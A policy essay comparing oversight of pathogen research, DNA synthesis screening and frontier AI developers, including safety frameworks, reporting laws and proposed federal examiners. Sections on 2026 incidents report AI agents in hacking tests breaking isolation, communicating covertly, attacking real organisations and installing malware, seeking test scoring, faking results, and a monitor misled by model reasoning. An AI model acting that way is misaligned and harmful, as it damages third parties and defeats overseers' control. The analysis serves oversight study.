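In 2018, a team at the University of Alberta in Canada published its reconstruction of horsepox, a smallpox relative that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for the work because it hoped to make a vaccine. Critics feared that the publication would help someone recreate smallpox. Reviving an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes, so the July policy would probably prevent an American university from doing similar work with a federal grant. If Tonix paid, the university would have to report the work, but Tonix could do it in its own laboratory without reporting it.

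It can also be hard to tell who paid for an experiment. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron coronavirus with an early strain of the virus. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice. Omicron alone killed none, and the early strain killed them all. NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that NIH grants had only helped develop tools the team used. The city's health commission had approved the work under local rules that applied regardless of who funded it.

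The table shows whom the main federal rules cover. For the NIH rules, it assumes that the institution's federal grants come from NIH.

| Rule | Federally funded project | Private project at an institution with federal grants | Laboratory with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| July 2026 policy | Funding ban and review | Assessment and yearly report | Voluntary |
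| Current NIH Guidelines | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Draft NIH biosafety policy | Would be binding | Would be binding | Voluntary |

In August 2026, NIH published the draft policy in the table's last row, which would replace its Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight from genetically modified material to natural pathogens, toxins and other biohazards. Each local committee would need at least two members from outside the institution. The draft would also create a national centre to collect the accident and near-miss data that Ritterson and Casagrande found missing.

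Any institution with NIH funding would have to apply the new rules to all its relevant laboratory research, whoever paid for it. An institution without NIH funding would not have to follow them, although NIH asked the public how to persuade such institutions to comply. A laboratory like the one in Reedley would be outside the new rules too.

### Delays and scientists' objections

Federal agencies had until 18 October to set up the July policy's review body and until 17 November to publish their guidance. A week after the second deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still showed no NIH guidance and classed the policy as a future change. The draft biosafety policy also remained under consideration.

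The delay matters because research that NIH has already flagged cannot restart until the guidance and the review body are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Forty projects were on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Scientists quoted there object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

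SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want stricter rules fear the policy's vague wording will make matters less clear. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

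Lipsitch's worry is well founded. Almost any experiment on drug resistance could produce the third outcome, so whether the definition covers it depends largely on whether reviewers think it could also have significant consequences for society. A scientist may not know the answer until the review is over, and may choose a safer topic instead. A list of microbes is easier to follow, but would leave out any new threat until someone added it. The guidance could make the broad definition clearer by including examples of permitted and forbidden experiments.

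The policy may also push some work out of universities. A company that wants an experiment that would be awkward for a university to report can do it in-house, where fewer outsiders would see it. Any rule tied to funding carries this risk, and a stricter rule gives companies more reason to move work in-house.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, generally requires a university, company or individual to have a licence to work with microbes that can cause human disease, regardless of who funds the work. The requirements are stricter for more dangerous microbes. Laboratories must report accidental infections, and the Public Health Agency of Canada can compare the number of accidents with the number of licences. American officials cannot make this comparison because they have no complete list of laboratories.

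Britain's rules on genetic modification and pathogens apply regardless of who funds the work. In the 1970s, Britain had the same worries about gene splicing as the United States, but treated them as a matter of workplace safety. From 1978, anyone planning such work had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, which also oversees factories and building sites. Under the current rules, from 2014, a laboratory must notify the executive before it first genetically modifies organisms, and needs its consent for the two most dangerous of four classes of work. Separate rules cover natural pathogens, and a 2001 antiterrorism law lets the police demand better security at sites that hold the most dangerous ones.

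These laws do not guarantee safety. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed British site that a government institute shared with a private vaccine company. The laws also do less to control which research is done. Canada's law covered the Alberta laboratory but did not stop the horsepox project. British inspectors mainly check whether a laboratory can contain an organism, and leave much of the judgement about dual-use research to funders and universities.

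The gap in American regulation is therefore partly a result of how the rules were designed. Canada and Britain require private laboratories to identify themselves and meet safety standards, and this hasn't closed down their biotechnology industries. Congress has done the same for select agents, so it could do it for other pathogens. The July policy is stricter than Canadian or British law about which experiments are too dangerous to do, but it doesn't apply to privately funded research. A country that wanted both broad coverage and strict limits would have to combine Canada's coverage with something like the American ban, and no large country has tried this for long enough to show how well it works.

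### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory can order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence it wants, or buy a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA on site. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that in 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse. By the middle of that decade, these organisations had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

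A careful DNA supplier uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, an employee asks for more information and may refuse the order. Many large suppliers follow a shared protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. One member, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, also states publicly that it complies with federal screening standards for suppliers to federally funded customers.

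Voluntary screening puts careful firms at a disadvantage, because they pay for a benefit that everyone shares. Suppose a supplier fills 100,000 orders a year at $100 each. Screening software costs $2 an order, and 1% of orders need $300 of an expert's time. Screening then costs $500,000 a year, or $5 an order, and a competitor that skips it can charge 5% less.

Suppose that screening removes a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that the supplier's DNA leads to a million deaths. That saves ten lives a year on average, worth $142 million at the government's value of a statistical life. But a supplier worth $50 million could lose no more than that in court, so screening reduces its expected liability by only $500 a year. The firm might still screen for reasons of reputation or conscience, but the savings in liability would not be enough to persuade it.

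A careless supplier also attracts the customers whom the others turn away. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. Up to a fifth of suppliers could still sell without full checks if that goal were met. Monrad, Janika and Tessa therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. This would help, but making those suppliers screen would be much better.

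On 5 November 2026, the White House tightened the rules for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA. Under a 2024 framework, suppliers had largely attested to their own compliance. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the new rules. Buyers must use certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. New benchtop synthesis machines must block jobs that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

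According to Harvard Medical School, universities and other NIH grantees must buy DNA from certified suppliers starting 13 July 2027, and benchtop machines starting 11 October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding.

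The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, because one system is simpler than two. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would give the U.S. Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for anyone, including foreign companies, who sells synthetic DNA or the equipment for making it to people in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026.

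Suppliers would have to screen orders against an official list of dangerous sequences and verify their customers. They would also need a way to share information about suspicious orders without exposing customers' private data, so that they could detect patterns across several companies. The government would audit suppliers and send test orders at random intervals. To limit the burden, the bill allows faster reviews for universities and other institutions with a good record, and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks.

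Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company, and could order the violator to stop. In the example above, skipping the checks saves a supplier $500,000 a year. If a court awarded the maximum no more than once a year, damages alone would make cheating unprofitable only if the supplier had at least a two-in-three chance of paying them each year. Losing business is probably a stronger deterrent, because anyone who receives federal funds could buy only from suppliers that comply, and a court order could stop the illegal sales altogether.

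Many of the companies that would have to comply with a screening law support one. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter for compulsory screening in June 2026, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers' support makes commercial sense, since a law would impose the cost of screening on competitors that now avoid it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that foreign suppliers might adopt the American standard to keep their American customers. But she also lists regulatory capture among the risks. Large suppliers could, for example, press for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

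The bill had not passed by mid-November. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. NTI wants the two bills merged and passed early in the next Congress. If they have not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

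Regulating suppliers is easier than regulating laboratories, because there are fewer suppliers and every order leaves a record, but it covers less. Screening orders would not have affected the vials at Reedley, and it does not show how safely a customer handles the DNA after it arrives. Gronvall points out that there are other ways to alter an organism, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

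### A single national agency

Some biosafety specialists want one national agency to take over the scattered federal rules. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the select agent programme, NIH oversees its grantees, and NIST will test DNA screening. Under the July policy, each agency that funds research also writes its own guidance, subject to White House approval. S. 3741 attributes slow policymaking to this division of authority. It would order the White House science office to review all federal biosafety and biosecurity powers and advise whether to move some of them to a single body, possibly a new one.

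There is a good case for such an agency. It could keep one register of laboratories and employ inspectors who visit many kinds of site. Local officials who found another Reedley would know whom to call. If the agency did not fund research, it would also have less reason to be lenient with the scientists it oversaw. It might work faster, too. According to NTI, the November screening policy arrived 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order.

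But moving offices into one building would not give them power over private laboratories. Only Congress can grant that power, and it could grant it to an existing agency instead. Neither Canada nor Britain relies on a single agency. In Canada, the public health agency shares the work with the food inspection agency, which oversees many animal pathogens. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive shares it with the interior and agriculture ministries. Both countries have laws that apply to everyone.

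One agency would also be a single target for political pressure. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules before the public sees them, and a new biosafety agency's rules could face similar review. With several agencies, one may notice a laboratory that another overlooks, though none of them noticed the one at Reedley.

A licensing law for all laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens would therefore do more than a reorganisation, and Congress could pass it first. The CDC already inspects private companies under the select agent programme, so it could start by licensing work with the most dangerous pathogens not on the programme's list while Congress decided whether a new agency was worth the disruption. Because the laboratories that most need inspection are the least likely to apply for a licence, the CDC would need a clear instruction to investigate unlicensed sites, as well as more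 inspectors.

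## AI companies as overseers of their own dangerous research

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) is in much the same position as a privately funded biology laboratory. The developer decides for itself whether a model is too dangerous to build, use internally or sell, though the leading developers have published the rules they intend to follow.

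### How a company safety framework works

A company safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold. A framework for cyberattacks might work like this:

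1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help.
2. It chooses a test, such as 100 simulated networks for the model to attack.
3. It sets a threshold, such as breaking into half of them.
4. It lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, such as filters that block hacking requests and better protection against theft.
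5. A committee or an executive looks at the results and decides whether staff may use the model and whether customers may.

Some laws name dangers that a company's framework must cover, and outsiders sometimes help with the tests, but the company sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Small choices about testing can change the result. Suppose a model is tested on 100 networks and has a 45% chance of breaking into each one on any attempt. It will break into about 45 if the company allows one attempt per network, and about 83 if the company allows three independent attempts. If the threshold lies between those numbers, the number of attempts allowed determines whether the model needs the safeguards.

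Mengesha (2026) finds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use levels of this kind. Their policies name the decision-making bodies and firmly commit the companies to holding back a model if it lacks the required safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its threshold for critical hacking ability, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place (Fortune, 2026). Pausing work can let competitors get ahead, so this is some evidence that the frameworks are more than publicity. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and no law required anyone outside the company to agree that the new controls were good enough.

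A company can also reorganise the people who assess risks. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for each type of danger all reported to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

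### What the frameworks leave out

Twenty leading AI companies promised to publish a framework when they signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares those commitments with six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a published framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. In China, 17 companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024, which include testing models before release. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek, one of the signatories, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

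*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one framework had no explicit risk tolerance. Without one, people can check whether a company kept to its thresholds, but not whether the thresholds are strict enough.

Mengesha mainly criticizes the policies for assuming that prevention will work. They have no plan for a model that copies itself out of the company but cannot improve itself further, or for a cyberattack that also disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. They also lack a plan for coordinating with the company's rivals, cloud providers and the government in an emergency. Mengesha attributes these gaps to incentives, because the company would have to pay for preparations that would benefit everyone, as a DNA supplier does when it screens orders.

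Competition can also weaken safeguards. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. A company might reasonably argue that its restraint achieves little once a rival has released something equally dangerous. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

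Outside reviewers have also found gaps in a company's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several parts of the argument weak. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after release, and a few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

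### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law does not prescribe any particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework, but may break the law if it falls short of a strict one. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputes the accusation.

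New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025 or in some other way.

| | Published framework | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Required | Optional | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
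| New York | Required | Optional | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Required | Not required by the AI Act itself | 2 days for the worst damage to infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches |

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring outside evaluation. CSIS reports that earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required it, but legislators removed the requirement.

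These laws apply only partly to models that a company keeps to itself. In California, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, so the public cannot see them. The European code focuses on placing models on the market. It calls for further tests throughout a model's life, but it is less clear what a company must do for a model it never plans to sell.

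*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a duty to report risk assessments can backfire if the law sets no minimum for them, because a company can avoid reporting by assessing less.

Arnold and Llerena also examine the rules on reporting incidents, which use the same definition in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They object that reports are meant to help the government find out whether an incident was dangerous, so the law should not make reporting depend on already knowing that.

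### Voluntary review by the federal government

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems on its own. The White House then considered making developers of such models prove them safe before release. But according to CSIS, the executive order it issued in June only set up a voluntary system in which participating companies give the government access to a model before releasing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that does much of the pre-release testing, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

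A voluntary review before release has two gaps. A company can decline to take part, and reviewers may never see a model that never goes on sale.

In practice, the government has more influence than the order suggests. On 12 June, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but names no official who confirms it. Secret reviews may prevent a dangerous release, but outsiders cannot check what standard the reviewers apply or whether it is the same for every company.

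### Who found the 2026 incidents

The AI agents in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

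Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company revealed its role two days later. But one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and using the internet, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it did not understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume. Similarly, United's warning never reached the crew of the airliner that crashed near Washington in 1974.

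OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 24 July, it found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An error in the setup had left the models connected to the internet. On 27 July, Anthropic told the two organisations it could reach. Neither had noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR.

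| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed the break-in first | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Around 11 July | Hugging Face | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | September |

Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of Anthropic's announcement. Google also confirmed one, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges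 independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents placed too little blame on its models. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, since the models had been told that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing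 was real.

Outsiders had little power to require anything of these companies. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a state hearing in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, Mission Local reports, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. A stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly outside audits. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the incident.

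### The investigators and the three dismissals

METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Three researchers spent six days at the company, which gave them over a thousand full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

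METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that some of its editing decisions were affected by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and its account of the attack is detailed and unflattering. But an investigator that needs an invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, whereas the NRC's inspectors can enter a nuclear plant without one.

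Anthropic offered METR better terms. Their agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety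 ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. A company needs to protect secrets, especially about models that can hack, but METR relied on OpenAI's employees to answer its questions, and OpenAI decided what they could share. The researchers fear that the company's statements about their dismissal have already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, the next investigation will be harder even if the dismissals were justified.

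### The cryptography findings

Research on encryption is dual-use, because attackers can exploit the same newly discovered weakness that shows defenders what to replace. In 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with several such discoveries.

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

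Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

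Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had published other results, on the type of mathematics that the newer standards use. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that these results did not break the standards. Publishing these findings and restricting the others looks sensible, since the restricted ones concern encryption that people still rely on. But a company made both choices, and most of the people a mistake would harm, such as bank customers, had no say.

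The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The joint statement supports her argument, because if two rivals found weaknesses independently, others probably can too.

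Her argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. If a foreign laboratory is two years behind, a six-month pause would give banks and hospitals more time to replace their encryption and leave spies less to steal in the meantime. A three-year pause would let the laboratory find the weakness first. The right length depends on how far behind the laboratory is, and the NSA is more likely to know this than Anthropic or OpenAI.

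### The case for company oversight

Shavell's first test for choosing between regulation and liability is who knows more about the risk. In AI, the developer clearly knows more. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. An outside inspector with a small sample would probably have found nothing. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 test runs involved a break-in, so an inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one.

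Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it first saw signs of unintended internet access. Government is often slower. The White House, for example, published its DNA screening policy 15 months late. But speed helps only once the right people know about a problem, and at OpenAI it took from late May until July for them to find out.

The best argument for trusting the companies is that they have disclosed failures voluntarily. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Instead it told them, published its findings and later issued a harsher judgment of its own models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, but only after outsiders had called for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

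These disclosures depended partly on luck. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, which came five days after Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruders, the other cases might have stayed hidden much longer. Mission Local also describes a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents they have found but not disclosed.

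Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary reporting also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because sharing more information attracts more scrutiny. If every developer had to report its breakouts, a company that admitted one would no longer look worse than a rival that kept quiet. OpenAI, which opposed the stricter bill in 2024, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

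## Proposed institutions for overseeing private developers

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

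Under all these plans, outsiders would check the developers' work. The plans differ on who defines the hazard, who examines the models, who can stop the work and at what stage, and what happens if the examiner is late or short of staff.

### Testing without the power to block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a plan for a federal system built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests some models by agreement. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In an analysis of the plan with the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, Fatima Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep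 up.

Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each evaluation takes a team six weeks. A team can finish about eight a year, so two teams can finish 16, and the other 14 models go on sale without a complete evaluation. If the models had to wait instead, the shortage of evaluators would delay releases and cost the developers money. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar shortage in the late 1960s, when its caseload outgrew its staff and the average wait for a construction permit nearly tripled.

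A rule that holds models back until examiners have tested them gives developers a reason to lobby for more examiners, though they could also lobby to abolish the rule. OpenAI's plan would give them no such reason, and a government that wanted to weaken the tests could leave examiner posts empty. The plan therefore does little to address the critics' concern that commercial and political pressure loosens rules over time.

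Private auditors would also visit each large developer once a year, but Khan notes that they would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Since there are only about five leading developers, Khan thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's additions

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days after OpenAI's plan, would let the government block the release of an AI model. It covers only models that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse.

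Developers would test their models, publish a summary of the results and protect the models against theft. They would also hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could also fine companies based on their worldwide revenue, with larger fines for repeated violations.

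The strength of a power to block models depends on the grounds for using it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises an October Politico report on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The damage thresholds are low for a technology that could kill millions, but "imminent" is a demanding condition, and a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon within two years might not meet it.

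Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the whole industry advances. He still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

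*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the plan in more detail. Developers would assess the risk each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as sales. Each developer would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. This would close a gap in the current voluntary reviews, which may never cover a model that the developer does not sell. It also responds directly to the premise that society cannot learn by trial and error, because an examiner could stop a model before anyone had used it.

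Amodei agrees that even if most companies were completely safe, the "defection of one company" would be enough to endanger everyone. A federal law would bind every large American developer. To deal with China, he relies on blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which might slow Chinese developers but would not make them more careful.

One proposal would slow self-improvement by making developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26.

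Waiting does not prove that a model is safe. By the rule of three, 90 days without a serious incident is only evidence that such incidents happen less than about once a month. The delay is useful mainly if people use it to test the model and strengthen their defences. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model from November to January for this purpose.

### Federal examiners inside the companies

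*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. It borrows from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories, and the practice of stationing federal inspectors permanently at nuclear plants.

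Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the national laboratories would work on it with defence, intelligence and health officials. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents. Companies now set their own thresholds, but under this scale a developer could no longer avoid a safeguard by choosing an easier test or a higher threshold.

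The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and review the safeguards while a model was being built. Unlike METR's investigators at OpenAI, they would not need an invitation or have to leave after six days. They could also notice a small problem, such as the messages between agents that one OpenAI team saw in late May, before it became serious.

However, the framework doesn't explicitly let the examiners stop a model. Managers could resist them, as managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted the industry's own inspectors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down. To prevent this, Congress would have to give the examiners, or an agency backing them, the power to halt work.

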